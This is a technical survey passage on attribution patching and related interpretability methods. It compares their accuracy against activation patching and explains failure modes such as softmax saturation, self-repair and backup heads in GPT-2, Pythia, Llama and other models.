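In 2024, Kramár and colleagues did what they call the first systematic study of attribution patching. They treated the results of activation patching one component at a time as the ground truth, and asked how many of these patches a researcher would need to run to find the components with the largest effects. They used openly released language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

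### False negatives among queries and keys

The experiments patched each attention head's query, key, value, and output before the final matrix $W_O$, one at a time, at every token position. Separate experiments patched neurons. The measured output was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

Two of the prompt pairs isolate simple behaviours. In one, the model reads the city name Barcelona and has to name its country. The noise prompt has Beijing instead. In the other, the model has to complete "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica", and the noise prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley". This second task, known as indirect object identification, recurs in most of the later studies and is called the names task below.

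Kramár and colleagues compare methods by counting the forward passes each needs to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects. The count includes the passes used to estimate the effects and those used to patch components in order of estimated effect size until all $K$ have been found. A perfect ranking would need $K$ patches. If a method ranks nine of the ten most important components first and the tenth at position 5,000, it finds nine after nine patches but needs 5,000 to find all ten. A false positive adds only one patch, so false negatives can raise the count much more.

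Attribution patching beat every alternative in the study, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text, where a patch disturbs much more than one behaviour. But Kramár and colleagues' plot of true rank against estimated rank for the city prompts in Pythia-12B shows that the method ranked many components with large effects far down the list, especially queries and keys.

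Saturated attention weights would produce this pattern, because queries and keys act through their own head's softmax while values and head outputs do not. The plot gives some direct evidence for this explanation. It marks each query and key by the largest change in any attention weight when that component is patched, and many of the false negatives had small gradients even though patching them changed a weight substantially.

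### Recomputing the softmax

The first fix in AtP\*, as Kramár and colleagues call their improved method, replaces the gradient through the softmax with the actual change in attention weights. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of the output measure with respect to each attention weight.
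3. Combine the noise query at position $i$ with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights $a_{ij}^{\text{patch}}$ that a real patch would produce.
4. Multiply each change in weight by its gradient and add up the results:

$$\hat{I}(q_i) = \sum_j \big(a_{ij}^{\text{patch}} - a_{ij}\big)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

In the saturation example from the previous section, the first of two scores falls from 8 to −2, which changes the first weight by −0.880 and the second by +0.880. The gradients with respect to the weights are the two values, 1 and 0, so the estimated change in the output is −0.880. This matches the true change, whereas the ordinary gradient gave an estimate of −0.0034.

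A key takes more work, because every later position attends to it. A direct calculation would recompute all the weights at each attending position for each key, which takes on the order of $T^3$ operations for a prompt of $T$ tokens. However, patching one key changes only one score at each attending position, and the softmax then has a simple closed form. Let $\Delta$ be the change in score $j$, $g_j$ the gradient with respect to weight $a_j$, and $\bar{g}$ the attention-weighted average of these gradients. The estimated change in output at one attending position is

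$$\frac{a_j\,(e^{\Delta} - 1)\,(g_j - \bar{g})}{1 + a_j\,(e^{\Delta} - 1)}$$

For small $\Delta$ this reduces to $a_j (g_j - \bar{g})\,\Delta$, the ordinary gradient estimate. The formula needs one evaluation per pair of positions, on the order of $T^2$ in all. Kramár and colleagues report that correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The correction removed most of the false negatives among the attention components in the city example. This is better evidence about their cause than the marked plot, because only the treatment of a single softmax changed. The evidence comes from one prompt pair in one model, though Kramár and colleagues also found compute savings in their overall comparisons on other prompts and model sizes.

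The fix still relies on a gradient for everything after the attention weights. If patching a query changes what a later head attends to, and that head is saturated, the estimate misses the effect as before.

### Dropping layers from the backward pass

The second fix, GradDrop, deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. It computes a separate estimate for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting to zero the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then averages their sizes. For one prompt pair, the score is

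$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|$$

where $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped. The divisor is $L - 1$ because dropping a component's own layer removes its whole estimate.

The component in the earlier example has a direct effect of +1.00, an indirect effect of −0.90 and an indirect estimate of −0.99. If it sits in the first layer of a four-layer model and its indirect effect runs only through the third, dropping the first layer gives 0, dropping the second or fourth leaves the estimate at 0.01, and dropping the third gives 1.00. The GradDrop score is the sum of these, 1.02, divided by 3, or 0.34. The true individual effect is 0.10, so GradDrop turns a false negative into an overestimate, which a real patch will correct.

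The benefit shrinks with depth if the cancellation depends on a single layer. With 36 layers, the same component would score only 0.038, which is nearly four times the original estimate but less than half the true effect.

GradDrop clearly improved the ranks of the worst-ranked neurons on the city prompts. To check whether cancellation had caused the poor ranks, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios for the three most serious false negatives were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

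The method needs up to $L$ backward passes, and the extra computation isn't always worthwhile. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs already removes much of the problem. Recomputing the softmax was still useful with this averaging.

### Bounding what the search missed

Either fix can still leave false negatives, so Kramár and colleagues devised a test that puts an upper limit on the effects of the components a search leaves unpatched.

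The test puts each component into a random set with probability $p$, patches the whole set at once, and repeats this many times. For component $n$, let $\bar{i}_+$ be the average effect of the sets that contain it and $\bar{i}_-$ the average effect of those that don't. If effects add up, the difference between the two averages estimates $n$'s individual effect, because the other components contribute equally to both. This takes much less compute than patching every component separately, because each patch provides information about all of them.

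Next comes a hypothesis test. Suppose that $n$ has an effect of at least $\theta$. The test computes

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference. A large $t$ means that the data would be unlikely if the effect were that big. The smallest $\theta$ that the test can reject is an upper limit for $n$, and the largest such limit among the unpatched components applies to all of them.

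Kramár and colleagues applied this test to the components outside the top 1,024, at confidence levels from 90 to 99.9 per cent. In one case a fairly large false negative remained, and they found it reasonably early. In another case no such false negative remained, and the upper bound on the size of any missed effect kept falling as they added samples.

The bound assumes that effects are roughly additive, but they are not when components can replace each other. In the three-position head of the previous section, zeroing either key alone lowers the output by 0.003, while zeroing both lowers it by 0.330. With $p = 0.1$, the random-set estimate for each key would be about 0.036, because some sets contain both keys. This estimate is inaccurate for both effects, since it is eleven times the individual effect and a ninth of the joint effect.

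### A second-order correction

Recomputing the softmax corrects one known nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang instead correct the estimate for the curvature of the entire network after the patched component. If $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation, the error of attribution patching is

$$I(n) - \hat{I}(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ contains the terms of third order and above. The full Hessian would be enormous, but only its product with $\delta$ appears in the formula. A first backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the product of that gradient with $\delta$. The corrected estimate takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

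For large patches, the multi-step version divides $\delta$ into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the gradient and the correction at the start of each part. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score is its size relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\, \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}(n)|}$$

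A score near 1 means curvature could change the estimate by as much as its own size. The suggested threshold above which to correct components is 0.1 to 0.3.

With all other attention scores fixed, the second derivative of the weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)(1-2a)$, and the reliability score simplifies to $|\delta|\,|1-2a|/2$. In the saturation example this is 5.0, which correctly flags the original estimate as unreliable. However, the correction only moves the estimate from −0.003 to −0.020, while the true change is −0.880. Using five steps gives −0.950, which is within 8 per cent but takes ten backward passes. Recomputing the softmax gives the exact answer here with much less computation.

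$\tilde{R}$ can also miss an error entirely. If the attention score rises from 0, where the weight is one half, to 10, the gradient estimate of the weight's increase is 2.5, but the weight can rise by only 0.5. $\tilde{R}$ is zero because the second derivative at the starting point is zero. This error is at least an overestimate, which a real patch would expose.

Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies estimates that are wrong by more than half in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of these errors but flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is more useful for saving compute. On the names task in GPT-2, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the compute.

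#### Results on fourteen model–task pairs

The main results are for attention head outputs on three tasks: the names task, factual completion, and a greater-than task in which the model completes a year so that a war ends after it began. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
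|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Greater-than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | not reported |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
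| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The one-step correction reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen pairs. The exception was the names task in Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that a single second-order step overshot and doubled the error. Using five steps reduced the error to below its original value.

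The correction can bring an underestimated head closer to its true rank. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 (counting from zero) detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect on the names task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a search that patched only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

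The factual results are harder to interpret. After five steps, the errors are still between 32 and 64 per cent. On the three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients along each head's own path, the errors after ten steps were 63.9, 32.0 and 40.6 per cent, almost identical to those of the five-step correction. Both methods should approach the patching effect as the steps become finer. Their close agreement suggests that they have nearly converged, but to something other than the reference value. On the names task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.5 per cent with 35, although more steps should have reduced the error. Some of the remaining error therefore probably comes from a source other than curvature, but that source is unclear.

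### Local or downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network and little from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They argue that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are therefore structurally incomplete. Their conclusion appears to conflict with Kramár and colleagues' finding that a head's own softmax caused most of the false negatives among attention components.

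The two studies patched different components. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, neurons, feedforward layer outputs and the residual stream, but not queries or keys. A head's output comes after its softmax, so any error for a patch there must arise later in the network. The result for heads is therefore compatible with the 2024 finding, but it provides little evidence about whether softmax saturation hides the effects of queries and keys.

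The comparison with AtP\* has a similar limitation. On head outputs in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report an error of 4.4 per cent for attribution patching, 2.9 per cent for AtP\* and 1.0 per cent for their own correction. But the softmax fix in Kramár and colleagues' AtP\* changes only the estimates for queries and keys, so it could not have improved the estimate for a head output. Zhang and Wang also had to write their own version of AtP\*. As they describe it, its GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original drops one layer at a time.

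The main evidence for the downstream claim comes from experiments on neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and applies a nonlinear activation function $f$. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of $f$ with the curvature of the full network's output with respect to $z$. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting attribution patching with $f''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750 per cent.

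These figures do not separate local from downstream causes. Write $M$ for the output as a function of the neuron's activation $h = f(z)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = M'(h)\, f''(z) + M''(h)\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the local contribution, $f''(z)$ multiplied by the slope $M'(h)$, and the second is the downstream contribution. The slope varies from neuron to neuron, so leaving it out could produce a low correlation and a bad correction even if the rest of the network were linear.

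A better test compares patching before the activation function with patching after it. Patching $z$ and patching $f(z)$ with values from the same noise prompt have the same effect on the output, so only the gradient estimate can differ. In Zhang and Wang's results, the median error fell from 35.2 per cent before the activation function to 4.3 per cent after it in Pythia-410M, and from 35.4 to 6.2 per cent in Pythia-2.8B. For neurons, most of the error therefore seems to come from the activation function. Kramár and colleagues had patched neurons after the activation function for this reason.

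### Correlations in recent models

Several studies in 2026 applied attribution patching to their own models or tasks and compared its estimates with the effects of real interventions. The correlations between the two range from almost perfect to almost zero.

| Study | Model | Component | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | GPT-2 | features in the residual stream | above 0.999 | not reported |
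| *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) | Llama-3.1-70B | attention heads | 0.983 | 0.60 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | GR00T N1.7 | attention output of a layer | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | π0.5 | attention output of a layer | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the effects, so a few very large ones can dominate it. The Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so the many components with tiny effects count as much as the large ones. This accounts for the gap between the correlations in Llama-3.1-70B, where the two methods agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads and about 91 per cent of the top 150, but ordered the rest quite differently. The overlap is more useful for finding the most important heads, though a shortlist of 150 would still miss about one in eleven of the true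 top 150.

The features in GPT-2 come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits an activation into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Patching one feature usually changes the residual stream very little, so a linear estimate should work well.

Wulff and Cangelosi studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, such as by changing "left" to "right", and then restored the original attention output in one layer at a time. Attribution patching tracked activation patching closely in GR00T N1.7 but hardly at all in π0.5. When the alteration reversed a direction, attribution patching gave slightly positive estimates for four layers in π0.5, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, although activation patching showed strongly negative effects, as low as about −0.35.

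This disagreement over sign does not explain the whole failure. Without the reversed directions, the Pearson correlation in π0.5 was still 0.097 and the Spearman correlation 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output. But depth alone can't be the reason, because the action module of GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers, its largest effects are in the first ten or so, and the estimates there were good. The models differ in several other ways, including how language reaches the part that chooses actions, and the experiment does not isolate any of them.

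A moderately accurate screen can still be useful if its results are checked by intervention. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, examines how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. At each decision, one backward pass scores all 1,600 heads. Exact ablation then tests the 40 highest-scoring heads and the 16 that rank highest across decisions so far. Saha Roy considers the gradient scores only moderately faithful to the exact effects, and therefore judges every set of heads by intervening on it. For choices between similar codes, exact ablation of the 56 nominated heads reordered the top of the ranking.

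Every attention component in the table comes after the softmax in its own head or layer, so the high correlations do not show that gradients would identify the important queries and keys in the same models.

### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Since the accuracy of attribution patching varies so much between models, a researcher may want to measure its errors on the model at hand. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents Guided-AP, which measures these errors and uses them to correct the other estimates.

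On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the components into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and patches a few from each group. It then calculates the median difference between the true effects and the estimates in this sample, and adds that median to the estimate of every component it does not patch. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

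The median matters because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors were 0, −0.01, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.90, the median would be −0.01, but the mean would be −0.19, and adding it would make nearly every estimate worse. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the average error on the names task in Gemma-2-9B was 1.93 times the average error without correction.

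The single-prompt method was tested on neurons, with 256 exact patches per layer. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer, it reduced the average error by 17 per cent on the names task, 20 per cent on subject–verb agreement and 26 per cent on factual completion. These reductions are relative to using the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and leaving the other estimates uncorrected. The reductions in Qwen3-32B were 14 to 18 per cent.

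Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B, so the gain is in the accuracy of many small estimates. Shifting the estimates of all the unpatched neurons by the same amount doesn't change their order, except where sign affects the ranking. The shift would also do very little to correct a severe false negative. If a component's true effect is −0.88 and its estimate is −0.003, moving the estimate by −0.01 still leaves it close to zero. A random sample of 64 of the 14,336 neurons has less than a 0.5% chance of including any particular neuron.

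Guided-AP can also use errors measured on some prompts to correct estimates on others, because the estimate for a given attention head is often wrong in the same direction throughout a task. It patches heads on a set of calibration prompts, averages each head's error, and adds that average to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average estimates by 75 to 79 per cent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no real patches on the new prompts. But on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 per cent.

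Learning which heads to patch on new prompts also gave mixed results. With 16 patches per prompt and the computation for calibration spread over 10,000 prompts, it reduced the error in Qwen3-8B by 12 per cent on the names task but increased it by 20 per cent on factual completion. In Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 29 per cent on the names task and 18 per cent on factual completion. Patching the heads with the largest estimates would have been better in the three cases where the error increased.

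Zhang and colleagues say the correction of the averages failed because of selection bias. On each calibration prompt, their procedure patches the heads with the largest estimates, so it often measures a head only on prompts where its estimate is large. The estimate's error on those prompts may differ from its error on a typical prompt. On factual completion, the calibration patches covered only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads. The procedure never patches a head whose estimate is near zero on every calibration prompt, however large the head's true effect, so that head keeps its original estimate.

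## Experiments that remove several components together

The studies in the previous section treated the effect of patching one component as the correct answer. Patching one component can miss compensation by others, so researchers also remove several at once and compare the combined effect with the effects of removing each one alone. They have done this for attention scores within a head and for whole heads.

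### How common attention self-repair is

The proof that attention self-repair shrinks the score gradient assumes that all positions with substantial weight contribute equally to the output. Edin and colleagues searched instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models for places where this nearly holds. They examined attention vectors, each of which contains the weights that one head assigns from one position. For every input, the search works as follows:

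1. Run the model forwards and backwards, and record each attention weight $a_j$ and its gradient $g_j$.
2. Score each weight by $a_j g_j$, and keep the vectors whose highest-scoring weight is in the top 1 per cent across the model.
3. Of these, keep the vectors with at least two weights above 0.01.
4. Calculate the coefficient of variation of $g_j$ over those positions, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Count the vector as self-repair if the result is below 0.1.

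Every input contained such vectors, averaging 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Edin and colleagues then ablated the two largest scores in each vector, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

The count is less informative than the ablations, because Edin and colleagues chose the thresholds only to get a countable set of cases to plot. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 attention heads, and passages from the fact-checking dataset FEVER average 336 tokens, so one passage produces about 172,000 attention vectors. Even 1,200 cases would be 0.7 per cent of them. The importance condition does not necessarily exclude many vectors, since 1 per cent of the weights on such a passage is about 290,000, more than the number of vectors. Longer inputs also produce more vectors, and the average length in the six datasets runs from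 78 to 1,184 tokens, which may explain much of the range in counts.

The rule misses some clear cases of self-repair. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Masking either of the first two lowers the output by 0.053, while masking both lowers it by 0.94, about nine times the sum of the separate drops. The search rejects this vector because the third weight is above 0.01 and contributions of 1, 1 and 0 have a coefficient of variation of 0.71. It also rejects the earlier example with values of 1 and 0.8, whose coefficient is 0.11. When Edin and colleagues raised the limit to 0.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, they found additional cases, but these had weaker self-repair.

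The rule can also count vectors that have almost no self-repair. In the earlier long-prompt example, two positions with the same value each have a weight of 0.05, and a thousand others share the remaining attention. This vector meets the conditions on weight and similarity, but masking one of the two positions lowers the output by 0.047 and masking both lowers it by 0.100, so the two effects are nearly additive.

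The number of cases is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often self-repair occurs in attention. The joint ablations show that scores selected for their similar contributions compensate for each other in real models, but not what share of a model's important queries and keys a single patch would miss. Removing only two scores may also understate the problem when three or more positions carry the same information. Edin and colleagues repeated the test with three scores in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and again found self-repair.

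### A softmax gradient for joint changes

Edin and colleagues' remedy estimates the joint effect without running joint ablations. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and alters only how the gradient passes back through each softmax:

1. Run the model normally and store the attention scores.
2. In the backward pass, compute the gradient $g_k$ with respect to each attention weight as usual.
3. Divide the stored scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 and apply the softmax again. This gives flatter weights $a'_j$.
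4. Use the flatter weights in the formula for the score gradient:

$$a'_j \sum_{k \neq j} a'_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

5. Pass the result back to the queries and keys.

Flattening moves weight to positions that contribute differently, so the differences $g_j - g_k$, which previously added almost nothing to the sum, now affect it. Edin and colleagues use a temperature of 2, which they chose based on results for Gemma-2-2B on two datasets.

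The exact derivative of a softmax at temperature $T$ has an additional factor of $1/T$. Their algorithm computes gradients "using" the flatter weights, but they do not specify whether it keeps this factor. The factor affects the gradients in the three-position head with scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, the weights change from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003 to 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. Without the factor, the gradient for each high score rises from 0.0017 to $0.480 \times 0.039 = 0.019$. The table gives the change in output when the replacement is zero.

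| | One key | Both keys | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.003 | −0.330 | −0.330 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.008 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Temperature 2, without the factor 1/T | −0.095 | −0.189 | −0.189 |
| Temperature 2, with the factor 1/T | −0.047 | −0.095 | −0.095 |

The estimate for both keys improves from 5 per cent of the true joint effect to 57 per cent without the factor, or 29 per cent with it. (In their own illustration, Edin and colleagues give the third position a weight of exactly zero. No temperature could change that weight, so the example needs a finite score.)

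Edin and colleagues developed the method by experiment, but a temperature of 2 also has a geometric meaning. Dividing every score by 2 moves all of them halfway to zero. Without the factor $1/T$, the method therefore takes the softmax gradient at the midpoint of a path on which all the scores fall to zero together. The earlier integrated gradients calculation, which gave each key half of the joint effect, used the same path but integrated over all of it. This suggests that the estimate will be poor when the softmax is still saturated at the midpoint. If the query is 20 instead of 5, for example, the scores are 20, 20 and 0, and halving them leaves the softmax saturated. The estimate for both keys together is then −0.0005, while the true effect is −0.333. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the scores may end up far from zero, and halving them will then not give the midpoint.

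The factor $1/T$ does not change the ranking of scores within one head. But it affects the scores of components in earlier layers, whose influence can pass through several softmaxes or through none. The factor makes a path through two softmaxes a quarter as strong and leaves a path through values alone unchanged. The complete method, GIM, also halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values and again where queries multiply keys. In the three-position head, these two halvings shrink the estimate from −0.189 to −0.047. GIM's scores are therefore better suited to ranking components than to predicting how far the output will move.

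Edin and colleagues found that the raised-temperature gradient was closer than the ordinary gradient to the joint effect in the cases of self-repair they had selected. This sample favours the raised-temperature gradient, because the selection rule selects vectors in which the ordinary gradient should be too small.

#### Recomputing the softmax for one key

Kramár and colleagues' correction recomputes the attention weights exactly, but it gives the same −0.003 as patching for one key in the three-position head, because it keeps the other key's score at 5.

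Changing both keys before recomputing the softmax would give the correct −0.330, but a researcher would first have to know which keys to change together. One head attending over 336 positions has 56,280 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

#### When the joint effect is the wrong one

Some perturbations change only one of the interacting scores. Suppose a prompt mentions Barcelona twice and a head reads both mentions. The researcher needs the joint effect of both keys if the noise prompt replaces both mentions with Beijing, but the individual effect of the changed key if it replaces only one. In the three-position head, the raised-temperature estimate of a single key's effect would be about 29 times too large.

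The method flattens the softmax the same way in both cases. Edin and colleagues call it a naive solution and suggest that later work predict which scores a given perturbation will change.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Compensation between heads works differently, because a later head can change what it does after an earlier one is removed. The first known example comes from GPT-2 small on the names task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that the last step of the task depends mainly on three name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads, called backup heads, took over the copying. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation in a larger model and named it the Hydra effect.

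McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined which heads in GPT-2 small do the compensating. They measured the direct contribution of each later head to the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. If a head contributes $x_c$ before the name movers are gone and $y_c$ afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

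Two heads that normally lower the correct answer's logit accounted for 39 per cent of the recovery. When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, these heads reduce that word's logit, which McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. On the names task, they respond to the name movers' prediction. Without that prediction they suppress less, so the margin recovers even though no other head has taken over the copying.

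The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to the correct name while the name movers are active, and after the ablation they attend to it more and copy it. In both cases, the name movers' output enters the later heads' queries and changes where they attend. It is less clear what information the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the change that points in the output direction of the correct name, most backup heads behaved almost as before, so some other information in the name movers' output must control them.

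### Layer normalization

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identified another source of compensation that requires no change in any head. Before each block and before the final logits, GPT-2 normalizes the residual vector, dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing one component usually makes the vector smaller, so the normalization scales up what remains.

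Suppose a head adds 1 in the direction of the correct name, other components add 2 in that direction, and unrelated information adds 4 at right angles to it. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean and a constant factor, the vector has length 5, and its normalized component towards the name is 3/5, or 0.60. Without the head, the length is 4.47 and the component is 0.447, a drop of 0.153. If the model had kept dividing by 5, the component would have fallen to 0.40, a drop of 0.20, so normalization offsets about a quarter of the loss.

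The ordinary gradient includes this rescaling and gives an estimated drop of 0.128. Edin and colleagues instead use what they call layernorm freeze, which treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. In the example, this gives 0.20, the effect the head would have if the scale stayed the same. This estimate is closer than the ordinary gradient to what the head itself supplied, but further from what ablation shows.

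The divisors can also be frozen in the forward pass. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, recorded the divisors in intact GPT-2 small and reused them after removing the name movers. They measured how much each backup head's ablation effect grew after this removal. With the divisors frozen, the backups kept 81 per cent of this growth, so rescaling accounts for about a fifth of it.

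### Removing the name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues measured the compensation on the names task by removing the three name movers, the eight backup heads documented in earlier work, or both. The intact model's margin averaged 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops in margin | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

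Removing the name movers together reveals no more than removing them separately. But when the backups are removed too, the joint drop is almost twice the sum of the separate drops. A search that combined only the heads with the largest individual effects would have missed this interaction, because none of the eight backups ranks among the top 20 under single ablation. Even with all eleven heads removed, the model keeps about half of its margin, so other heads must also support the behaviour.

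The direct contributions show how much compensation the small drop of 0.28 conceals.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The name movers' contribution falls by 2.52, nine times the fall in the margin. The documented backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17, so the documented backups provide slightly less than half of the heads' compensation. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that heads working against the correct answer also provide a substantial part of the compensation.

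To test whether the backups' response affects the output, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while keeping the backups' outputs at their original values. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which is less than the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen, so something else probably compensated for part of this second intervention too.

#### Why a gradient sees the compensated effect

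Compensation between heads can affect a gradient even though a gradient never removes a head, because the later heads also respond to small changes. Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter. The margin fell from 2.58 to 2.50 at the first step and to 2.36 after complete removal. Without compensation, the first step alone would have lowered the margin by about 0.63, a quarter of the name movers' direct contribution.

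Extrapolating linearly from the first step predicts a total drop of 0.32, compared with the actual 0.23. The gradient and the ablation mostly agree here, and both are far below the direct contribution of 2.52 because they include the compensation.

A simplified model shows the extreme case. Let $q$ be the signal from the name movers and $b$ the signal from a backup that is needed only when $q$ is missing:

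$$f = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

In the intact model, both signals are 1, so the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Removing either signal leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Gong and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Removing the name movers sets $q$ to 0 and raises the derivative with respect to $b$ to 1, so the gradient can then detect the backup.

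### Comparing each head before and after removal

Conditional co-ablation is Gong and colleagues' method for finding backup heads. It needs a known set $S$ of heads to remove, here the three name movers, and then scores every other head $u$:

1. Ablate $u$ in the intact model and record the change in all the output logits.
2. Remove $S$ and record the logits again.
3. Ablate $u$ as well and record the further change.
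4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The score is high for a head that matters more after the removal. A head that was equally important before and after scores zero. If $v_i$ is the change in the logit of word $i$ and $p_i$ is that word's probability in the intact model, the size of a change is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift common to all the logits, which would not affect the probabilities. The method therefore measures changes in the whole output distribution, whereas the gradient methods in the comparison use only the margin between the two names.

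Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores separate the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
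| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

GradDrop, the gradient method that omits one layer at a time, does best in the intact model but still ranks the backups poorly. When it scores the change caused by removing the name movers, it is almost as accurate as ablation. The three methods differ by at most 0.06 in each column, but each improves by 0.26 to 0.34 when it scores how much more a head matters after the removal instead of how much it matters in the intact model. For finding backups in this circuit, the choice of what to score therefore mattered more than the choice between gradients and ablation.

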